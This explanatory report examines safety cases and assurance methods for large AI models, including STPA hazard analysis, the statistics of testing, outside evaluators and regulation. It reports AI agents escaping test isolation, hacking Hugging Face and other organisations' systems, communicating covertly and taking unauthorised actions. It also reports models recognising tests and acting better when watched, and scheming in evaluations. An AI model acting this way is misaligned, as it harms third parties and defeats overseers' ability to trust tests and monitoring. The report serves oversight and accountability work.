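Each step of the argument should normally be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The autopilot tree does not meet this standard. A nose-down command just below the guard's limit would get past the guard but might cause a descent too fast for the crew to correct, so claims 2 and 3 could both be true and claim 1 false. The maker therefore needs to add what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim and support it with evidence. Here, the side-claim is that any command small enough to pass the guard leaves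 the crew enough time to correct the descent.

Reviewers can attach a recorded doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the tree. One defeater for claim 3 is that the altitude warning and the autopilot might get their altitude readings from the same sensor. If that sensor failed, it could cause the descent and silence the warning. Before finishing the case, the maker has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The refuted ones stay on file so later reviewers can see whether someone has already answered their doubts. A team can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

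Evidence counts according to how much it favours the claim over its opposite. Suppose that before the simulator trials, the maker gives claim 3 a 50 per cent chance of being true. The trials all used a working height sensor. The chance that all 40 crews would recover might be 98 per cent if the claim is true and 95 per cent if it is false, because the trials left out the failure that matters. By Bayes' rule, the successful result raises the probability of the claim to

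0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent

With a failed sensor in the trials, the chance of 40 recoveries might be only 5 per cent if the claim is false. The same result would then raise the claim's probability to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent. In both cases the maker could truthfully report that every crew recovered. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish this measured claim from the useful claim that crews will recover in service. They ask for an explicit theory that connects the two.

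These rules would have made the gaps in the Nimrod case harder to miss, since nobody could have called the case finished while 40 per cent of its hazards were open. They might not have saved the aircraft, because Assurance 2.0 lets people accept remaining risks, as the project team did when it rated H73 tolerable. Like any method of argument, Assurance 2.0 also helps little if the people who approve the case have not read it.

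Bloomfield and Rushby also set a demanding standard for accepting a conclusion. They want a case to be indefeasible, which means that its reviewers cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. That depends on the reviewers' imagination, and the engineers of Ariane 5 did not imagine that the horizontal bias could exceed its limit. The remaining doubt is also difficult to quantify. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of the proposed techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of the techniques usually offered a plausible example instead of an experiment or a historical study.

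### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

There is very little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. This is not unusual. Habli and colleagues point out that researchers have not established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) observed that researchers knew little even about how safety experts saw the benefits of safety cases.

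Wilkinson's bridge and valve examples are the most concrete evidence here, because they show operators removing real hazards while preparing their safety cases. He also mentions an independent survey that found better safety management offshore. But he chose examples that favoured safety cases, and nobody can say how many deaths the changes prevented or whether an ordinary inspection would have prompted the same changes.

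Accident statistics are hard to use as evidence on whether safety cases work, because reforms tend to arrive together and disasters are rare. Piper Alpha, for example, led to both safety cases and a detailed rule on emergency shutdown valves. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average and safety cases halve the rate. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 61 per cent with safety cases and 37 per cent without them. Even if nothing else had changed, ten years without a disaster would therefore favour the claim that safety cases work by a factor of only about 1.6.

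Comparing industries does not settle it either. Airliner software has an excellent record under DO-178, which does not require developers to write a safety case, so good results are possible without one. British inspectors have also found that the quality of a case can be a poor guide to the installation it describes. Wilkinson reports that some well-run installations submitted poor cases, while some poor installations submitted cases that made them look better than they were.

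## Which assurance steps can be carried out for large AI models, 2023–2026

A safety case is the last of the eight engineering steps and depends on the other seven. Bloomfield and Rushby see two obstacles to carrying out those seven steps for a large AI model. Steps 1 to 5, from describing the environment to validating the requirements, are hard because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it. Steps 6 and 7, specification and verification, are hard because the model learned its behaviour from data, and engineers know little about how it works in any particular case.

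Looking at a single deployment removes much of the first obstacle. Suppose a company that makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins, gives a coding agent access to its repositories, where it keeps its code and every earlier version. A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it read files, change code and run programs to complete a task someone has described. The code it writes is ordinary software, so the company can review it, test it or even prove it correct as it would a person's code, but the agent's actions while it works are much harder to assure.

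| Step | What the company can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | List the repositories, tools, network connections and people around the agent | Control over everything the agent reads, since files and web pages can contain an attacker's instructions |
| 2. System requirements | Describe each task and often write tests for the result | One lasting statement of what the agent must do |
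| 3. Hazard analysis | Study how people, software and the agent could cause harm together | A reliable list of what the agent is capable of |
| 4. Safety requirements | Forbid particular actions, such as sending code outside the company | An agreed limit on how often failures may happen |
| 5. Requirements validation | Have independent reviewers compare the rules with the hazards | Good reason to think the list of hazards is complete |
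| 6. Specification | Specify the permissions, logs and other software around the model | A specification of the model's learned behaviour |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Verify the surrounding software and test the whole system | Anything much stronger than testing for the model itself |
| 8. Assurance case | Set out claims, evidence and open doubts | A theory that connects test results to safety in use |

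### Why the gaps remain

An altitude-hold autopilot has the same requirement on every flight, but a coding agent gets a new one with every request, usually in a sentence or two of ordinary English. Given the request "Make the dose calculation faster", a good programmer would take for granted that the doses must stay the same and that they may not switch off a test that the new code fails. The company can write down these two rules and many others for the agent, but it cannot list everything that a request leaves unsaid.

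Developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but they can't write a model from a description line by line, as a programmer writes code from a specification. They can only train the model towards the description and then test how close it came. Lee and colleagues write that developers discover a model's capabilities after training. A new version may therefore be able to do something that the hazard analysis assumed was impossible, which reopens step 5. They add that the supplier may update a model without notice. The pump company would then lose configuration control, and its test results would describe a model it no longer uses. It could avoid this by requiring a fixed version in its contract.

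The most basic gap is theoretical. Nobody can calculate from a model's training data and rewards how often it will exceed its instructions, the way a bridge builder can calculate from drawings how far a span will sag. Assessors therefore have to treat the model as a black box. They run random tests, check whether small changes to the input disrupt its output, and deliberately try to make it misbehave (red-teaming). Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods deliver "very low confidence".

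It is also unclear how good the agent has to be. Aviation rules specify how rare a catastrophic failure must be, but AI developers have mostly defined how large a harm must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023 and revised in 2025, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A faulty pump program that killed three patients, as the Therac-25 did, would be far below this threshold. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers should analyse representative everyday uses as well as the worst cases, because a minor risk can become intolerable when millions of people are exposed to it.

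Comparing the agent with human programmers would give the company a standard, but perhaps too lenient a one. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that people are 100 times less willing to tolerate deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than those caused by human drivers.

### Hazard analysis around a black box

Hazard analysis is the step that transfers best, because much of it concerns the people and software around the model. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He tried one called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed and which aviation and car companies use. It has four stages:

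1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands or receives feedback. This includes managers, reviewers and monitoring programs as well as the agent.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing or wrong, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or too short a time.
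4. They work out what could cause each of these failures.

At the pump company, one command would be an order to suspend the agent. Security staff might never give it, give it an hour late, or lift it before they understood what had gone wrong. The analysts would then ask why each of these might happen, which would not require any knowledge of the model's weights.

Mylius studied a fictional agent that did research inside an AI company, a scenario for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case. The agent could read and change code and use the web, and nobody knew whether it was trustworthy. Mylius analysed one hazard, the agent sending confidential data outside the company, and examined four unsafe commands in detail. Some of the causes he found were technical, such as an unchecked failure in the routine that clears the agent's memory. Others were human or organisational.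 A reviewer might trust the agent too much, or security staff might lack the authority to stop it when research managers wanted to finish a project.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The study clearly shows that STPA can be applied to an AI agent, but it is weaker evidence that STPA works better than the alternatives. No second team analysed the same system with a different method, the earlier safety case was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

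The effort required does not seem to be a good reason to skip the exercise. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and Google estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot did not involve an AI model.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

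Suppose that the agent's developer runs 10,000 realistic tasks and sees no serious failure. By the test-time formula, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent fails on fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000:

−ln(0.05) / 10,000 ≈ 3.0 / 10,000 = 0.0003

At that rate, the agent would fail about once every three days if the pump company gave it 1,000 tasks a day, and 30,000 times a day if all the developer's customers together gave it 100 million. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests do not show that.

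To lower the limit to one failure a day across all customers, the developer would need about 300 million tasks without a failure. Computers could run that many, since customers run as many in three days, but the developer would also have to detect any failures. A person who took five minutes to check each task would need 25 million hours, or about 12,500 working years. An automatic grader would be much faster but would make mistakes. If it missed half of all serious failures, the limit from 10,000 clean tests would double to 6 in 10,000.

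The calculation also depends on the tests resembling real tasks. Public coding tests tend to be short and tidy, whereas a company's repositories contain old code, contradictory comments and passwords left in by mistake. Copies of a model share the same weights, so an unusual file that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Many failures could then occur together.

### Tests that the model recognises

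The limit of 3 in 10,000 also depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Conventional software can violate this assumption too. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. But someone had to write that program, and an inspector who had the code could find it. A model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and no inspector can yet rule this out by reading its weights.

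Suppose a model fails on one real task in 1,000 but never fails a test that it recognises as a test. If it recognised none of 10,000 tests, its chance of passing them all would be about one in 22,000. If it recognised 90 per cent of them, only the other 1,000 could reveal a failure, and it would pass them all about 37 per cent of the time. The developer could then claim only that the model fails on no more than 3 tasks in 1,000, which would allow up to 300,000 failures a day at 100 million tasks a day. If the model recognised every test, passing would set no limit on its failure rate in real use. In practice, the developer does not know how many tests the model recognised, so it cannot adjust the claimed limit to account for them.

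Models can recognise some tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people. The models did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for tests of coding agents. The models were asked directly, however, so the experiment does not show that they notice tests unprompted or behave differently as a result.

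A second group of experiments is more worrying. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, as an example of risk reduction. A new kind of training cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert behaviour fell when the experimenters made the models more aware of being tested and rose when they made them less aware, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the remaining 1 per cent as a residual risk, but the risk in real use could be higher.

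Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the company's automated audits. This figure counts only suspicions the model stated. In early 2026, Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and saw such remarks so often that it considered the test results little evidence about the model either way.

Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying tasks that customers gave the model, with private details removed. They can also monitor the model in service, where it has no test to detect, but any failure they find there has already happened to a customer.

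### What makes a reactor's limits measurable

If tests cannot establish that the model is safe, the company can try to keep it within limits that do not depend on its good behaviour. Reactor operators do this with a few instruments. Bloomfield and Rushby call the region in which a system stays safe its viability domain. Engineers can measure a reactor's viability domain because physical laws connect the instruments' readings to the condition of the fuel. They know from experiments roughly where damage begins, and they can set the limits well short of it. When a reading reaches a limit, they know to stop the chain reaction and keep cooling the core.

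A coding agent has something similar for a few hazards. Ordinary software can enforce permissions that stop it from changing the pump's dose program or connecting to an outside computer, however the model arrived at its decision. But no instrument can measure whether a permitted change to the code is harmless. A single wrong character can alter a dose, so code changes have no safety margin comparable to staying 50 degrees below the danger point.

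Some developers monitor the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. This can reveal intentions that its actions do not, but unlike a pressure gauge, it relies on a reading produced by the system being monitored. OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal misbehaviour. The company says it measures this reliability during training and before deployment.

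The pump company can also ask which failures it could undo. A repository keeps earlier versions, so programmers can reverse a bad change if they notice it before the software reaches a patient. But they cannot recall confidential code once it has left the company. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI frameworks to pay more attention to this difference, and to how much damage a wrong decision to deploy could do before anyone noticed. This suggests that the company should put the strictest limits on actions that nobody can reverse.

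### The dispute over safety cases for models

In 2024 two groups of researchers proposed that AI developers write safety cases, and both justified the proposal by citing their use in older industries. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls would prevent it from causing one. If neither is true, the developer may argue that the model is trustworthy, or rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

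Any current coding agent can write faulty code, so the pump company could not use the first argument for that hazard. It would rely mainly on the second, because that argument depends on reviewers and permissions rather than on the agent being trustworthy.

Marie Buhl and colleagues set out what a safety case for a frontier model should contain and how companies and governments might use it. They considered a wider range of harms than Clymer's group, which focused on catastrophes causing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The UK's AI Security Institute built on both proposals, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

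Feakins and colleagues object that this work uses the term "safety case" but little of the method. They also object that these cases start too late. This applies most clearly to Clymer's group, which chose to focus on the decision to deploy a finished model and so takes most of its evidence from tests at the end of development. For a coding agent, a case that started earlier would also cover which data the developer removed before training and whether the developer rewarded the agent for passing tests by cheating.

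They acknowledge that later work at the Institute also discussed development. But that work proposed separate cases for different stages, such as the first round of training, and they think this hides how the stages affect each other. They also found a published example that put evidence directly under a claim with no argument connecting them. Their own example, a case covering deception and help with weapons of mass destruction, traces the controls on each hazard from training data to monitoring after release. It is an outline drawn from published research, so it shows what such a case would look like but not whether any developer could complete one convincingly.

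Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, according to Mylius's summary, because it is so hard to secure a model against theft and to rule out scheming. Greenblatt also thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair reply to his second point but does not answer the first, because a developer could follow the through-life method perfectly and find that the evidence does not support the claim.

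In late 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby more broadly criticised the company and government frameworks they examined for relying on weak methods such as red-teaming, and for dealing with problems mainly by adjusting the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The best exception they knew of was a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which calls for a mathematical model of the world, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby welcomed the proposal but found only three of the eight steps (1, 4 and 7) in it. It did not explicitly cover hazard analysis, requirements validation or the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone parts.

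### Developers' risk reports and safety cases

Anthropic came fairly close to a safety case in 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report considered several ways this could happen, argued that each was unlikely, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with its conclusion, though not with all its reasoning. The outside review matters, given that the safety case for the Nimrod went largely unchallenged. But customers were already using the model when Anthropic wrote the report, so Feakins and colleagues' objection about timing applies.

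In late September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls these "an aspirational north star" but doubts they can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

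The guidelines contain many practical measures. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends the following:

- Clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit faults in their tests.
- Attack the training environment with partly trained models to find ways out before a later model does.
- Keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit.
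- Run live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically and alert someone on duty.
- Track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds above which work must stop.

Under the last recommendation, test recognition is a reason to stop, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Developers still have to find a reliable way to measure test recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

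These guidelines cover reinforcement learning, which partly addresses the complaint that developers write safety cases only at deployment, but they leave out deployment itself. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the measures would be enough but thought they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

OpenAI's statement of 18 November says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. Since its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026,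 it has also monitored every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. As a model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on training the model to behave well and on controls in the products around it.

Much of this is the layered protection that Bloomfield and Rushby found missing in 2024. The isolation and the permissions are ordinary software, which engineers can specify and verify by established methods. But the plan relies most on the model's learned behaviour after release, when the most people depend on the model and its developer has the least control over its surroundings. That behaviour also has the weakest assurance. So far OpenAI has described its process, but outsiders would need to read a completed case to judge whether its argument holds.

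### Uses that need more assurance than anyone can give

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that some systems should not contain AI at all. She attributes the absence of accidental nuclear detonations largely to conservative engineering, in which designers relied on simple mechanical devices and kept software out of the parts that prevent accidental detonation. For systems that command nuclear forces, she would allow only the most rigorous development practices, which means "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". She would also replace software with hardware wherever hardware is easier to assure.

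She wrote this before today's large models existed, but her objection still applies to them. They can do far more than the AI of 2019, but greater ability does not make it possible to show that such a system is trustworthy. She thought that trustworthy AI was out of reach for the foreseeable future, even with new hazard analysis methods such as STPA, which she invented.

Her rule does not obviously extend to the pump company. Its agent's code must pass human review, testing and a medical regulator's checks before it reaches a patient, and none of these steps requires knowing how the agent works. In nuclear command, by contrast, officers might have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, with little time to check an AI model's answer.

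## Who builds, tests and approves large AI models, 2023–2026

The infusion-pump company can review its coding agent's work, but it has no say in what the developer requires of the underlying model or whether the developer releases it. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's own safety thresholds, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year. The company that writes the thresholds also trains the model, runs most of the tests and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and their safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices.

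No customer has the influence over a frontier model that NASA had over the Shuttle or the Army had over Safeguard. NASA and the Army paid for the development and had a say in major changes, and an award-fee contract tied the profit of Safeguard's software supplier to regular reviews of its work. Developers of frontier models build them with their own money and sell them to millions of people, and few buyers could insist on seeing how the company made the model.

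### What outside evaluators may see

Governments test some models under voluntary agreements. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the American and British AI safety institutes examined an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They measured its biological, cyber and programming abilities, and found that people could trick it into giving answers it should have refused. The British body, now the AI Security Institute, also tests models with their cyber safeguards switched off, because the safeguards hide what a model can do. Anthropic credits the two governments' teams with materially improving the security of its systems. These teams are publicly funded, but they depend on developers to hand over the models and cannot stop a release.

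Private contractors such as Irregular build test environments and help run the tests. Anthropic calls these firms vendors, which suggests it pays them. Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have run in Irregular's environments without the usual cyber safeguards. The contractor supplies evidence for the developer's decision but has no say in it.

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, has had the most access. For that review, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It takes no fees from developers, though it accepts free use of their models. Its money comes from donors, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its terms varied a lot during 2026:

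| METR's work | What it could see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July–August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers; no use of the main model involved | Could remove any non-public information |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication, but did not |
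| AI's effect on Anthropic's own research, August–October | About 11 weeks of internal data, plus staff interviews | Could remove any non-public information |
| Staff embedded at Anthropic, from October | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Can remove only narrow, predefined categories |

The second arrangement was the weakest. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and say they expect different terms in future.

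The third arrangement gave METR much more evidence, but readers saw little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions, including that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

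A companion paper shows how little an outside reviewer's disagreement can change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. Anthropic had written the threshold and judged for itself whether its models had crossed it. METR could publish a different judgement, but did so nearly four months later, when the models were no longer new.

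### Three weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents should have been isolated from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that people inside the company had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in:

1. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent communicating through an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
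2. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
3. On 5 July, after an internal service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
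4. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
5. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
6. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

Hugging Face therefore learned who had attacked it a week after the attack ended and more than three weeks after the June alert. It had discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the report showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

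The monitoring tools worked reasonably well, but each group saw only part of the problem, and the people who could have stopped the tests did not know all of it. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour did not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause an activity or approve its restart. Some severe Shuttle faults also bypassed NASA's control board, but that board had clear authority over the software, while OpenAI was still clarifying who could make some of these decisions after the incident.

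Most of this account comes from OpenAI alone. The company brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The investigation covered what the agents did and why, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned remedies. Fortune (2026) also noted that the period was narrow. Nobody outside OpenAI has therefore published an independent account of why the June alert did not stop the tests.

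The investigators disclosed limits on their independence. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They also said they were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They stood by their conclusions and reported that, apart from the removals they disclosed, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions. METR had earlier argued that a full investigation should also look for causes in the model's training and check whether the remedies would work. According to The Decoder, that could take weeks or months, and the investigators had six days on site.

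### Anthropic, its contractor and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the environments were connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had known about the connection.

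The gap resembles the one between Apollo 11's radar and its computer. One company wrote the instructions, another built the environment, and apparently neither confirmed that the two matched. Checking the connection before each test would have been simple. Anthropic said that either company could also have found the problem by reading the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents on 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic acted fairly quickly once it had started looking, but the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that it could reach had not noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would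 ever have caught the incidents.

The first review also missed a fourth incident, from January, because its search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the incident about seven months later, in August, because it was assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization, to examine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models had written that they believed their surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that the models had played down evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. The open connection made the incidents possible, but the models'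 behaviour was also at fault.

A government test also went wrong, even though the testers were independent of the developer. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cyber tests. In that case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Pauses and new rules for testers

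After the incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI later pulled a planned model, Astra 6.1, because it was not aligned well enough. In every case the company itself decided what to stop, for how long, and what would justify restarting.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detail. The company paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, until it had built a program that could detect and block attempts to escape. Some stayed paused until a person could review them. Anthropic also disclosed that it had earlier, in April, frozen all changes for about a month because its teams were producing training environments faster than anyone could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of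 the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after repairing them. This was the kind of configuration control NASA had on Apollo, and Anthropic introduced it because, much as at NASA, changes were being made faster than they could be checked.

The same post admits that the security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of practices, including verifying the network isolation before each evaluation, confirming that the task is possible, telling the model explicitly what it may not touch, and monitoring each run so that someone can end it. These are sensible requirements for a supplier, but they increase the developer's control over its testers without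 giving the testers any more control over it.

The embedded evaluators are the larger change. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, 2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them almost as freely as to colleagues, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission and can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

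NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

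Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less authority. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and the agency that employs them can give the bank orders, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish what it finds. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme.

### The White House accord, European powers and two California bills

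On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and says they agreed to independent evaluations. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, so each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor and decide what the auditor sees. A company could also release a model over the auditor's objections.

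The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model at public expense, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But developers do not need its approval before releasing a model, whereas an airliner cannot enter service until an aviation authority has certified it.

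Two California bills from 2025 proposed to formalise private AI auditing. Under SB 813, as drafted that year, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits. Developers that failed or never applied could still release their models. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

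### Who should do the checking

People who want the state to employ its own engineers can cite NASA and the Canadian regulator at Darlington. The regulator could withhold a licence until it was satisfied with the software, and no evaluator of AI models has had that kind of power before a release. Engineers employed by the state also don't need the developer's goodwill to get their next job.

Legal authority is not enough without people who can use it, though. The FAA had full power over the 737 MAX but knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work. The AI Security Institute's incident shows that capable government staff can also make mistakes. A government may also decide not to use its powers, or may want a powerful model for itself. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).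 NASA's influence also came partly from paying for the software, and no government pays for most frontier model development.

Licensed private auditors could hire specialists more easily than a government department and move between companies as needed. But a company might choose a lenient auditor. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worried about the companies choosing their own reviewers. A system like SB 813's might make this worse, since certifying organisations would compete for developers' business. Even an adviser hired to be independent may not look closely, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. Refusing fees, as METR does, removes one source of pressure, but the auditor still needs the developer to grant access. A licensing law could deal with both pressures if the state assigned the auditors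 and specified what developers must show them.

Defenders of self-governance can say that developers know their systems best and can act fastest. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it saw suspicious transcripts, sooner than any regulator could have ordered it to. Both companies also published a good deal that embarrassed them. But their employees are less independent than the Boeing staff who approved designs for the FAA, because those staff acted under federal authority. Commercial pressure is also strong. When METR published its November findings, Anthropic was preparing a public share offering, possibly the largest ever.

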